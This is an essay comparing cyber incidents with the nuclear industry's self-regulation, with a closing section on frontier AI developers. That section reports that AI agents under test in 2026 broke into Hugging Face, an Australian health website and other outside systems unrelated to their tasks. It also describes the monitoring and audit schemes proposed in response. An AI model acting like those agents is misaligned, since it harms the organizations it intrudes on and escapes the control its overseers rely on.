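None of the gatekeepers carries out on-site peer evaluations like INPO's. Such a visit might well have caught DigiNotar's faults. Fox-IT's investigators found a firewall full of exceptions, logs stored on the machines they were supposed to monitor, and no record of when staff had activated the signing keys. DigiNotar had these faults while it held a government registration and a place in the major browsers. But visiting each of Swift's more than 11,000 users on INPO's two-year cycle would take more than 5,000 visits a year.

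The gatekeepers are also weaker than INPO at making sure that other firms learn from one firm's mistake. Comodo's trouble in 2011 came from letting resellers check that a customer owned a website. Comodo stopped the practice, but other authorities, including Symantec, continued it, and it contributed to Symantec's expulsion six years later, according to SSLMate. Those authorities could have read about Comodo, but after a comparable mistake at a nuclear plant, INPO would have sent the lesson to every plant and asked about it at the next inspection.

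Gatekeepers mostly set a pass mark, so a firm that has passed gains little by doing better. Under INPO's grades, a plant with a 2 still has a reason to want a 1. Gatekeepers narrow this difference by repeatedly raising the pass mark. Swift revises its controls every year, and a bank that fully complied in 2025 may fall short in 2026 without having changed anything. The CA/Browser Forum voted in April 2025 to shorten the life of a certificate in steps, to 200 days in March 2026 and 47 days by March 2029, so that a wrongly issued one stops working sooner. Google demands "evidenced continuous improvement" from certificate authorities, but describes this as what it expects when something has gone wrong.

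Nobody inspects the gatekeepers in the same way. INPO's members run the institute and submit to it. Google, by contrast, judges certificate authorities while running one of its own, and Microsoft sets terms for vendors whose products compete with its own. The gatekeepers' interests also limit what they police. Swift's controls protect a bank's connection to Swift, and the card standard protects card data. A company could satisfy both and still have its factories shut down by an attack like NotPetya.

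## Why no cyber incident produced an industry safety institute

Browser makers, card networks, Swift and Microsoft police only the part of other firms' security that affects their own business, and no group of companies has founded a body that inspects its members as INPO does. The best-supported reason is that no cyber incident has made the firms in an industry afraid of one another's failures. Other proposed explanations are the way cyber losses spread, the presence of an attacker, the lack of a single industry to organize, the government, the law, and the lack so far of a bad enough disaster. Most of these are right about some incidents, but none fits every case.

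### Seven cases and five conditions

The table sets seven cases against the five conditions that Rees's work and INPO's history suggest. The entries are judgements, and some are arguable.

| Case | Shared fate | Few, similar firms | Open to peer inspection | Sanction firms can't ignore | Regulator ready to step in | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | Developed later | Yes | INPO |
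| Electric grid, 2003 blackout and 2014 proposal | No | Transmission only | Transmission only | Bulk power only | Bulk power only | Mandatory standards; proposed institute never built |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Partly | Similar but numerous | No sign | Yes, from browser makers | Weak | Removal from browsers, common rules, public logs |
| NotPetya, 2017 | No | No | No | No | No | Sanctions, indictments, pledges, new insurance exclusions |
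| SolarWinds, 2020 | No | No | No | Weak | Weak | Rules for federal suppliers, since mostly withdrawn |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | No | Partly | Untested | No | Yes | Mandatory federal directives |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Partly | Yes | No sign | Yes, from Microsoft | No | Microsoft's new terms for security vendors |

Certificate authorities and security vendors suffer somewhat when one of them fails. A careless authority can put visitors to any website at risk, and a faulty security product can lead Microsoft to restrict every vendor's access to Windows. But a website that loses its certificate authority buys from another, and a company that drops CrowdStrike buys a competitor's product. A nuclear accident, by contrast, could turn the public against nuclear power.

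Three Mile Island is the only case with a full shared fate and the only one that led to an institute. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the five conditions came largely from INPO's own history, so the nuclear case was bound to fit them. Because only one case led to an institute, anything peculiar to nuclear power could also be the cause. For example, INPO's first president had commanded the first nuclear-powered submarine, and many others in the industry had trained in the same navy programme. That common background may have mattered as much as anything in the table.

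The six failures are more informative. Most explanations name an obstacle that kept companies from founding an institute. If that obstacle was absent in one of the six cases and companies still did not found an institute, it cannot be the whole reason. This test is rough because there are only six cases and they are not independent, since the same White House handled SolarWinds and Colonial within a few months. The grid proposal also did not follow a cyberattack.

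### Losses spread over many victims

The harm from a cyber incident is often spread too thinly to give any group enough reason to force a change. For decades, political scientists have studied focusing events, whose harm is concentrated. Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and defines a focusing event as sudden and fairly uncommon. It does harm, or shows that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on a particular place or community. The public and officials learn of it at about the same time.

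The theory fits the American government's responses well. Colonial comes closest to the definition, because filling stations in a few neighbouring states ran dry within days. It led to binding rules within three weeks. The SolarWinds intrusion went unnoticed for most of a year and had no visible victims when it became public. NotPetya was sudden, but its damage was spread across 64 countries and many industries.

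Birkland also found that an event changes policy most when an organized group is ready to use it. Scientists and engineers pressed Congress after earthquakes, but no comparable group did so after hurricanes. The antinuclear movement had been fighting new plants for years before the accident at Three Mile Island. Nobody had organized Maersk's customers or the hospitals that relied on Nuance for dictation, and most of them absorbed the loss or found another supplier.

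Birkland's theory is about which issues governments take up, and it explains little about what companies build for themselves. The Colonial Pipeline attack had nearly everything Birkland looks for, but it did not lead to an industry safety institute.

Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard define a creeping crisis in *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2020) as a threat to something a society values or depends on, which develops over time and across borders and gives warning through smaller events. Attention to it rises and falls, and the authorities never deal with it fully. Prevezianou (2021) applies the idea in *WannaCry as a Creeping Crisis*, and treats the worm's outbreak in May 2017 as one acute episode of a much longer problem. WannaCry used EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw that Microsoft had released a patch for two months earlier. Six weeks later NotPetya used the same flaw, and many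 companies still had not installed the patch.

The idea of a creeping crisis describes cybersecurity well, but it also fits nuclear power before 1979. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators cut back the emergency water, as the crew at Three Mile Island did 18 months later. Davis-Besse was running at low power and was not seriously damaged, and the lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island. A creeping problem can therefore end in a disaster that leads an industry to organize itself. The creeping-crisis idea helps explain why companies and officials neglect warnings, but not why one industry organized itself once the crisis became acute and others did not.

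Share prices are a more direct test of whether an incident frightens other firms. Researchers usually run an event study, in which they estimate from the rest of the market how a company's shares would have moved that week without the news, and count the difference from the actual movement as the effect of the news. *The Economic Cost of Publicly Announced Information Security Breaches* (Campbell, Gordon and colleagues, 2003) examined 43 breaches at American companies and found little effect overall, but a fall of about 5 percent when intruders had reached confidential data. *The Effect of Internet Security Breach Announcements on Market Value* (Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan, 2004) put the average loss at 2.1 percent over two days, and found that the shares of companies selling security products rose by about 1.4 percent.

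Other estimates are smaller. Acquisti, Friedman and Telang (2006), in *Is There a Cost to Privacy Breaches?*, found that share prices fell by about 0.6 percent across 79 breaches and that the effect soon faded. Kamiya, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Risk Management, Firm Reputation, and the Impact of Successful Cyberattacks on Target Firms*, found that American companies' shares fell by about 1 percent over three days when attackers had taken customers' financial information, but did not fall measurably after other cyberattacks. The loss was larger than the direct costs of the attack, which suggests some damage to reputation.

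These are averages over many ordinary breaches, and the worst cases did far more damage. Shares in the eight companies that reported losses from NotPetya fell by about 5 percent, and SolarWinds lost more than a third of its market value in a week. But these losses fell on the companies that had been breached. Hill and Schneeweis (1983) found in *The Effect of Three Mile Island on Electric Utility Stock Prices* that utilities with nuclear plants lost more value after the accident than utilities without them. Investors marked down even companies whose own reactors were running normally.

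Event studies measure only what shareholders lose. After NotPetya, customers of the infected companies also lost heavily, and a company has no financial reason to prevent losses that fall on others. This is the better-supported part of the diffuse-harm explanation, but it is incomplete. Card fraud is a very diffuse harm, yet the card networks wrote rules against it once the losses fell on their own customers. Diffuse harm seems to prevent action mainly where nobody who can set terms for other firms bears much of the loss.

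### An attacker to blame

A company that suffers an attack can present itself as the victim of a crime, while one that causes an accident has to explain its own conduct. The presence of an attacker shaped the responses to both NotPetya and the Colonial Pipeline attack. Governments answered NotPetya with sanctions and indictments, and senators treated Colonial largely as a victim.

If having an attacker were the main obstacle to self-regulation, accidents should have led to more of it than attacks did. The 2003 blackout, which was an accident, gives this some support. Afterwards, transmission companies founded the North American Transmission Forum, whose reviews copied INPO's visits. The Forum is the closest thing to INPO in any of the six cases, although it has no known grades or penalties. But the blackout also led Congress to make reliability standards mandatory, which may have influenced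 the companies too.

The CrowdStrike and DigiNotar cases count against the explanation. Security vendors founded no institute after the CrowdStrike outage, which had no attacker. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar's certificates even though an intruder had caused its failure.

When an incident involves an attacker, other companies can attribute the victim's failure to bad luck, as software vendors could after SolarWinds. This probably weakens their sense of a common problem, though it is hard to say how much from so few cases.

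### No industry of its own

INPO's members all run reactors, and safety is central to that work. Every industry spends money on computer security, but it is the main business of few. NotPetya hit a drug maker (Merck), a shipping line (Maersk), a parcel carrier, a food company and an advertising group. They shared no trade association or regulator, and an engineer from Maersk could have judged only part of Merck's network. For most of them, a computer failure was also one risk among many, and they could survive it.

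The explanation is also partly economic. *Critical Infrastructure, Cybersecurity, and Market Failure* (Chung, 2018) treats the protection of critical infrastructure as a public good, which benefits people whether or not they have paid for it. When one company secures its network, some of the benefit goes to customers and neighbours in other industries. An institute confined to one industry would still leave part of that benefit unpaid for.

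The lack of a common industry explains why there is no single cyber INPO, but not why there is no INPO for pipelines. The explanation fits NotPetya well but fits pipelines and the grid badly, because companies there do similar things with similar control systems and already belonged to trade associations. Companies also pay to belong to ISACs, so sector bodies are clearly possible. But an ISAC asks its members only to share warnings, and companies have been unwilling to let the same kind of body grade them.

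### A government that moved too fast or threatened too little

Some people think government regulation removed the need for self-regulation, while others think the government never threatened companies enough to make them regulate themselves. Each explanation could be true of different incidents, but the two imply opposite remedies.

The claim that government moved too fast for industry to form its own institute rests mainly on the Colonial Pipeline attack. INPO's founding under an active regulator counts against it, as does the response to NotPetya. For years after NotPetya, companies outside the United States and Ukraine faced no new government requirements as a result of the attack, yet they signed pledges and did not form an institute.

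The weak-threat explanation has more support. In February 2012 senators introduced a bill that Kayyem and Zabierek, in *Reframing the Debate on Cybersecurity Regulations*, call the first significant attempt to set mandatory cybersecurity requirements for critical infrastructure. Opponents said it would overburden companies and encourage box-checking, and business groups campaigned against it as big government. The sponsors replaced the requirements with voluntary standards, but the bill still failed in the Senate. Kayyem and Zabierek think the big-government argument persists today. After 2012 a company outside the few regulated sectors could reasonably expect Congress to leave it alone, so it had little reason to join an institute to head off a law.

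The best systematic evidence comes from Atkins and Lawson (2021), who interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior managers for *An Improvised Patchwork*, a study of the partnerships between the US government and the owners of critical infrastructure. The partnerships had worked much better in some sectors than in others. The best predictors of success were the nature of the cyber threat to a firm's own operations and the amount of regulatory pressure on it. Firms had more reason to cooperate if an attack could shut them down or if they had a demanding regulator.

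Competition within a sector and the government agency involved also mattered. Atkins and Lawson found that partnerships went better where the agency knew the sector from long experience, understood cybersecurity and had resources to offer. They also found that cooperation needs a high level of trust, which people often build through personal relationships and strengthen through repeated dealings. TSA's pipeline branch, with five staff in early 2019, had little chance of building that trust across the whole pipeline industry.

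Their evidence comes mostly from the participants' own accounts, so it is better evidence of how well cooperation works than of how often attackers get in. One can be a poor guide to the other, even in a sector with a good reputation. Banks and other financial firms are often described as leaders in cybersecurity, but *Cooperation amidst competition* (2021), a study of them by the same researchers, found considerable gaps.

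These findings explain the strength of the response in these cases better than its form. Bulk power had a regulator with real powers and got mandatory standards and the Transmission Forum, while local distribution had no federal cybersecurity regulator and got neither. Pipelines had both predictors after May 2021, since an attack had just stopped Colonial, the largest of them, and TSA could issue orders. Pipeline companies complied with the orders and negotiated over the details, but did not start inspecting one another. Regulatory pressure was probably necessary for INPO, but the pipeline companies' response shows that it is not enough.

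### Competition, antitrust and lawsuits

Taylor and Wolak asked why finance has nothing like INPO, and they list several ways in which nuclear power differs from banking: the structure of competition, the availability of substitutes, the value of secret information, the ease of monitoring risks, and price regulation. When regulators limit a utility's revenue, its owner gains little by running a reactor beyond its safe limits and stands to lose a great deal. A software company, by contrast, may win the market by releasing a product before anyone has checked the code thoroughly.

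Competition among security companies was the main reason at least one institution of this kind never opened, according to ISACA's *A Collaborative Approach to Cybersecurity*. Many leaders in the field tried to have banks and other financial firms set up a laboratory to certify the quality of common security software, much as Underwriters Laboratories certifies physical devices. The account comes from the researcher who led the project's research, so it is an insider's view of one failure.

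Competition may do more to prevent an institute from forming than to break one up. Many nuclear plants now sell their power in wholesale markets, and prices in Texas reached $3,000 a megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, when a reactor cost about $15 a megawatt-hour to run. Taylor and Wolak worry that such prices could tempt an owner to keep running a reactor that may be unsafe. Owners still let INPO's teams in, but they might never have agreed to this if they had already been competing when INPO was founded in 1979.

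Companies also fear that what they disclose will be used against them in court. *Cybersecurity Partnerships* (2016) names civil liability as an obstacle to cooperation and adds that the government is both partner and enforcer, so a company may be asking for help from the same government that will prosecute it. Antitrust law was probably never as large an obstacle as companies feared. In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

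Congress addressed these fears in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies share information about threats and defences with the government and each other. According to Mondaq's *Expiration Of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*, the act protects companies from antitrust claims and liability for sharing, and it overrides state laws that might forbid it. The public cannot obtain what companies submit to the government through freedom-of-information requests, and companies do not give up legal privilege or trade secrets by submitting it. The act also lets companies monitor their own networks without risking a suit under wiretapping laws.

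This helps companies exchange warnings but would do less for an institute, because the act covers technical matters such as signs of an attack and the measures that stop it. INPO's most useful findings concern problems such as managers not enforcing their own standards. A report of that problem in a company's security team would probably fall outside the act, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want it much more than a list of hostile internet addresses.

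The law is also close to expiring again. It lapsed on 30 September 2025, at the start of a government shutdown, and again early in 2026 before Congress extended it to the end of September. A stopgap funding law then extended it to 11 December 2026. Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026) calls Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, a roadblock to a longer renewal because he wants the renewal to address free speech. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations want the annual defence bill to renew the law through 2035, as the House version does. A vote to begin debating the Senate version failed 50 to 46 in July, and debate had not yet begun. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) calls the bill's future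 uncertain, with Democrats about to take control of both chambers. The December deadline still stood on 23 November, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026).

The first lapse tested, on a small scale, how much the law matters. If fear of lawsuits keeps companies from sharing threat data, they should have shared much less once the protection was gone. Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the effect on sharing seems to have been limited. But the lapse was brief, and companies probably expected Congress to restore the protection, so the test was weak.

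INPO managed without such a law by keeping its evaluations private. In 1992, 13 years after INPO's founding, a federal appeals court ruled in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* that the NRC could withhold INPO reports it had received voluntarily. Candour is harder to protect legally in an industry full of competitors and lawsuits, but the nuclear case suggests that companies with a strong enough reason to cooperate will find a way around the legal risk.

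### Whether any incident has been bad enough

Perhaps cybersecurity has not yet had an incident comparable to Three Mile Island. No cyberattack has killed people in large numbers, and most companies that suffered one recovered within weeks or months.

The size of the damage does not explain why Three Mile Island led to an industry safety institute and cyber incidents did not. Three Mile Island killed nobody, and cleaning up the reactor cost about $1 billion. NotPetya probably cost more, even after adjusting for inflation, and it stopped factories and ports across the world. People feared Three Mile Island because it showed what could happen, and Birkland's definition of a focusing event also covers events that reveal possible harm. SolarWinds also showed that much greater harm was possible, but this frightened few people outside the field.

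The claim that nothing has been bad enough is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can always wait for a worse incident. It does predict that a large enough disaster would produce an institute, and the Colonial case gives some reason to doubt that. A longer shutdown would have brought stricter rules, and people would still have needed petrol. Attacks have since moved closer to what people fear. Attackers struck water and wastewater systems in several states in the summer of 2026, and an industry coalition responded by urging Congress to renew the information-sharing law, Federal News Network reported.

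A lethal attack would be more likely to produce an institute if it hit a product that people can give up. If a hacker crashed one company's self-driving taxis, passengers could avoid every company's taxis, so the other companies would have the same reason as the nuclear utilities to worry about the weakest firm. A lethal attack on a hospital or a water plant would be more horrifying but might do less to bring the industry together, because patients and householders cannot go elsewhere.

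### Why cyber insurers have not played the nuclear insurer's part

Insurance might have supplied the sanction that the cyber cases mostly lacked. An insurer can act as a private regulator by inspecting customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. NEIL does this using INPO's grades. Woods and Moore's *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* starts from the same possibility, that cyber insurers could serve the public by assessing their customers' security.

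John Gudgel's dissertation, *Insurance as a Private Sector Regulator and Promoter of Security and Safety* (2022), compares insurance in nuclear power, environmental pollution and health care cybersecurity. Gudgel built a database of more than 5,600 health care breaches between 2005 and 2021. The dissertation concludes that insurance can improve the safety of firms that use new technologies, but leaves open how often it does so. Nuclear power is the most favourable of the three settings for this.

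In a later article, *Insurance and the public–private management of risk*, Gudgel (2023) compared nuclear plants' liability and property premiums with key measures of their safety and found that the two were related. The prospect of lower premiums may lead owners to run safer plants, or insurers may charge less for plants that already have good safety grades. Both are probably true, and together they would create a useful incentive, but the comparison alone cannot show how much of the industry's improvement the insurers caused.

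The Price-Anderson Act requires reactor owners to show the NRC that they can pay for harm to the public, and most do so by buying insurance from one pool, American Nuclear Insurers. In WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), a representative of the pool says that insurers created it in 1956 to combine their resources and that it has covered the vast majority of the industry since. An owner who dislikes the pool's terms cannot easily go without cover or buy it elsewhere.

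No federal law requires cyber insurance, and few companies demand it of the firms they do business with, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington think tank. Worldwide premiums rose from $6.5 billion in 2021 to $13.9 billion in 2022, but growth fell below 4 percent in 2023, and the American market shrank slightly in 2024. Many customers now find the product unattractive, and an insurer that demanded a two-week inspection would lose many of them to a competitor that sent a questionnaire instead. FDD also warns that compulsory cover would raise prices unless insurers could first offer more of it.

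The shortage of data that held cyber insurers back in 2014 persists. FDD's *How a Government Reinsurance Program Can Accelerate Maturation* (2025) finds that they still cannot price the risk accurately, and describes premiums as volatile and cover as full of gaps. But nuclear insurers started with less data, selling cover in the 1950s when there had been almost no commercial reactors to learn from. Chatham House (2019) explains that the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 later used probabilistic risk assessment to estimate the risk without a history of accidents. This method works out how likely each part of a plant is to fail, then combines these chances to find how likely the whole plant is to fail badly.

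The method is harder to apply to attackers than to equipment such as pumps, because attackers look for the weak part and change tactics once defenders have fixed it. Cyber losses can also hit many policyholders at once, whereas a reactor accident happens at one site. Fear of such widespread losses is behind the new war exclusions.

Cyber insurers lack data, but the lack of a trusted inspector may be a bigger problem. NEIL did not have to learn to judge control rooms, because INPO was already doing it. A cyber insurer has to judge each customer itself, usually from a form that the customer fills in, and the customer may not know about the account that will let an attacker in, as Colonial did not. Insurers and an institute would therefore each need the other to exist first, as in the 2014 grid proposal. Hayden and colleagues hoped that federal reinsurance would get both started, and FDD was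 still proposing it 11 years later.

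## What the cyber record implies for AI developers

The companies that build the most capable AI systems, usually called frontier developers, have no institute like INPO. The history of cyber incidents gives some reason to doubt that they will ever found one. The argument has four steps:

1. An industry founds a safety institute after a shock that makes every firm fear the other firms' failures.
2. Harms that are spread out and recurring don't add up to such a shock, because companies and governments absorb them and explain them one at a time.
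3. The harm that AI has done so far is of this kind.
4. AI may therefore never have a founding disaster, even if the total harm becomes very large.

Several writers have made similar arguments. Trout (2025) warns in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that "an AI Three Mile Island" would damage the reputation of the whole industry, which no single developer has enough reason to protect. Trout also cites a 2025 paper by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that draws lessons for AI from cybersecurity, though its subject is liability and insurance. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) compare AI with nuclear power and cybersecurity in *Catastrophic Liability* to work out who should be liable for a disaster.

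Bhardwaj's October 2026 opinion article, *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, is more hopeful. Bhardwaj thinks the largest AI firms increasingly understand that they are "hostages of one another", and wants them to regulate themselves before a disaster, whereas the nuclear industry did so after one. If AI firms can do this, the first step of the argument is wrong, because the fear of a disaster would be enough to make them act.

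Many people object to the common comparison between AI and nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics point out that AI has uses across the economy, is digital and hard to detect, and develops quickly and unpredictably, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, since learning that a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI is also informative. Most of the critics' points also apply to ordinary software, which is a reason to look at cybersecurity as well.

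### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, which had nothing to do with their task. The attack hurt no one and did minimal economic damage.

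Amodei acknowledged that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organizations during tests.

An OpenAI agent also got into an Australian government health website, including a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, reports that the government called the incident unacceptable and its disclosure inadequate.

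These incidents fit the argument only partly. They recurred, and no victim suffered enough to force a change. But each did a small amount of damage to one or a few identifiable victims, while the harm from card fraud and the Log4j repairs was spread across many. They look more like Davis-Besse, the near miss whose lesson did not reach the operators at Three Mile Island.

Amodei worried that AI companies would make the same mistake as software vendors, who saw SolarWinds as one company's failure. He wrote that the Hugging Face attack was easy to dismiss for that reason, and because it did little damage. He thought every frontier developer should act as if the attack had happened to it, which is close to what nuclear executives told one another in 1979. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked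 computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

Even that might not produce an institute by itself. A botnet on that scale would cost at least ten times the usual estimate for NotPetya, but it would spread the cost in much the same way, across companies in every industry and country. The main difference is that everyone would know whose agents had done it.

### What companies and governments did

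The first responses came from individual companies. Axios reported that OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI paused training of its latest models in late September after disclosing that its agents had probed American government websites.

In his essay of 12 September, Amodei proposed that every frontier developer admit embedded evaluators, outside experts with the same kind of access as employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both its training process and its finished models. He took the idea from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. He also wanted developers in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and governments to seek a similar understanding with China.

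Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Amodei within hours and pledged to admit evaluators too, the news agency ANI reported. Embedded evaluators were working at Anthropic by the end of November, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump at the White House. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and for attempts to get into systems they should not reach. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees both. The accord has no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise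 it. It also does not specify who the auditors will be or what they must test.

CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to form their internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet.

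The Australian government went further on 10 November, when it announced that it would legislate duties for every frontier developer that wants to operate in the country, with a new regulator to enforce them. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. The government has not published a draft, a start date or a definition of which companies the law would cover. A government review of the health website incident, released the same day, recommended exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses. Piper Alderman notes that the plan for the law does not limit how the government could use what companies disclose. Without such a limit, developers may be as reluctant to report as electric utilities were with NERC.

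The AI industry's nearest equivalent to a safety institute is still a plan. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to support safety research and share good practice, but its announced aims did not include inspecting members. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three hoped to open it by early 2027, according to a report by The Information cited in Stan's *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (2026). The body would set standards for testing models before release and reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors.

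| Scheme | Who checks the developer | Penalty for failing | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outside experts with employee-like access | None | At work in Anthropic |
| White House accord | An auditor the company hires | None in the accord itself | Auditors due by 31 December |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Probably auditors that it certifies | Not announced | Planned for early 2027 at the latest |
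| Australian AI Standards | A new regulator and independent evaluators | "Significant penalties" | Announced, without a draft law |
| Amodei's proposed US law | Government agencies or licensed outsiders | Regulators could block a model | Proposal only |

This is already more than companies did after NotPetya, and incidents that hurt nobody prompted much of it. If the Standards Authority opens in early 2027, it will have opened about as long after the Hugging Face attack as INPO did after Three Mile Island. But as of early December no company had agreed to let its competitors inspect it, and none faced a penalty from the others. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, summed up the eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay as "no new laws, no real enforcement".

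New voluntary principles have also continued to appear. On 4 December executives from six AI and technology companies attended the Buckingham Palace launch of the Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles had sponsored. The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026) reports that the principles call for developers and the companies that deploy their systems to share "proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms", but that their drafters did not intend them to shape future regulation. They resemble the pledges that technology companies signed in 2018.

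### Whether AI developers share a fate

AI developers depend on one another's conduct more than most of the companies in the cyber cases did. The public knows only a few of them and may not distinguish carefully between their products. After an incident involving one frontier developer, Australia planned rules for all of them. A frightened public could also give up advanced AI more easily than electricity or fuel, since the first widely used chatbot appeared only in November 2022. Giving it up will become harder as more companies rely on it.

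AI developers also make the system that fails. NotPetya's victims could blame Russia, and Colonial could blame criminals. When an AI agent breaks into a website that nobody told it to attack, there is no outsider to blame, and the developer is in the same position as the nuclear utilities or CrowdStrike. But criminals and governments will also misuse AI, and a developer can then present itself as another victim. Kierans and colleagues think AI companies should remain responsible when others misuse their systems. They point out that nuclear operators stay liable for harm done by third parties if the operators' own security was inadequate.

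But being "hostages of one another" can also give firms a reason to take more risk. Among nuclear utilities, it gave each a reason to make the others safer. Bhardwaj describes a race, in which one firm that pushes ahead recklessly may compel the others to follow. Utilities in 1979 faced little of this pressure because they barely competed.

It is hard to tell which kind of dependence is stronger in AI. Amodei thinks companies can use competition to improve safety, which he calls a race to the top. He says that when candidates choose Anthropic over other firms because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell those firms why, and the firms then become much more interested in the practice. This is a milder version of the private meeting where utility executives see one another's grades. It probably works best for practices that job candidates can see and care about, and the evidence for it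 is Amodei's own account.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company has to be near the front of AI development to lead such a race, which also pushes its rivals to build more powerful AI faster. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

A developer may also gain from a rival's failure, as Maersk's competitors could after NotPetya. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI that September and preparing to go public. If the incidents at OpenAI had frightened investors away from AI in general, Anthropic would have been in a poor position to do so. Anthropic went ahead with its plans, which is weak evidence that investors did not yet expect one developer's failure to hurt the others. Karpf agrees with Amodei that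 commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but doesn't want the industry to police itself.

### The other four conditions

AI developers are few and similar, a condition they meet better than any industry in the cyber cases. Six of the chief companies' leaders met in one room at the White House, and an engineer from one company could understand another's work. But an institute of the largest American developers would leave out their Chinese competitors and everyone who adapts smaller models. David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's proposals "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't. Amodei would apply his proposed law only to frontier companies, which addresses much of that complaint but not safety advocates' concern that people can download small models and strip out their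 safeguards. The 2014 grid proposal had the same difficulty with small utilities.

Secrecy is a much greater obstacle to peer evaluation in AI than it was in nuclear power. A visiting engineer might see how a rival trains its next model, probably the most valuable thing the rival owns. Embedded evaluators avoid this problem because they do not work for a competitor, and they could see more than INPO's inspectors do on a short visit. But with embedded evaluators, nobody takes better practices home to another developer, and no developer has to explain a bad result to its peers. Certified auditors could partly make up for this if the Standards Authority collected their findings and shared the lessons without naming the company, as INPO does.

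Competition law may also limit what the companies can agree on. Amodei writes that some of the coordination he wants is legally difficult without government help. An agreement among competitors to slow down their products is much closer to what antitrust law forbids than sharing cyber threat warnings is.

No AI company can yet punish another for carelessness. The Standards Authority's founders modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American brokerage firms. FINRA's power comes from the law, which requires most brokers to belong to it, and the SEC oversees it. The AI companies reportedly wanted government oversight too, but settled for a body without it when a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration. Because no law requires membership, a developer that disliked the Authority's judgement could leave, much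 as a chemical company could leave Responsible Care.

Other sanctions might develop from the voluntary commitments. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, from the libertarian Cato Institute, suggests that the Federal Trade Commission could punish a company that breaks a public promise made in the accord. The institute also welcomes the freedom to choose an auditor without a government licence. But that freedom lets a company replace an auditor it finds too strict, whereas a utility cannot choose its INPO inspectors.

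Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards already carry some legal force. American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, even where the whole industry does less. In 1932 a court found a tugboat operator at fault for not having a working radio receiver, even though most tugboats lacked one, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that sank. A developer that skipped an audit its rivals had accepted might lose a lawsuit on similar grounds. But a victim would have to prove that the developer caused a large loss, and the victims in 2026 lost little.

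The United States also has no equivalent of the NRC for AI. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that the Senate left for its pre-election recess without advancing a broad AI bill. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed federal safety standards, independent audits before release and compulsory reporting of serious incidents. After her party's gains in November, she could chair the committee in the new Congress. The bills for a joint cyber and AI investigation board would not create a regulator either.

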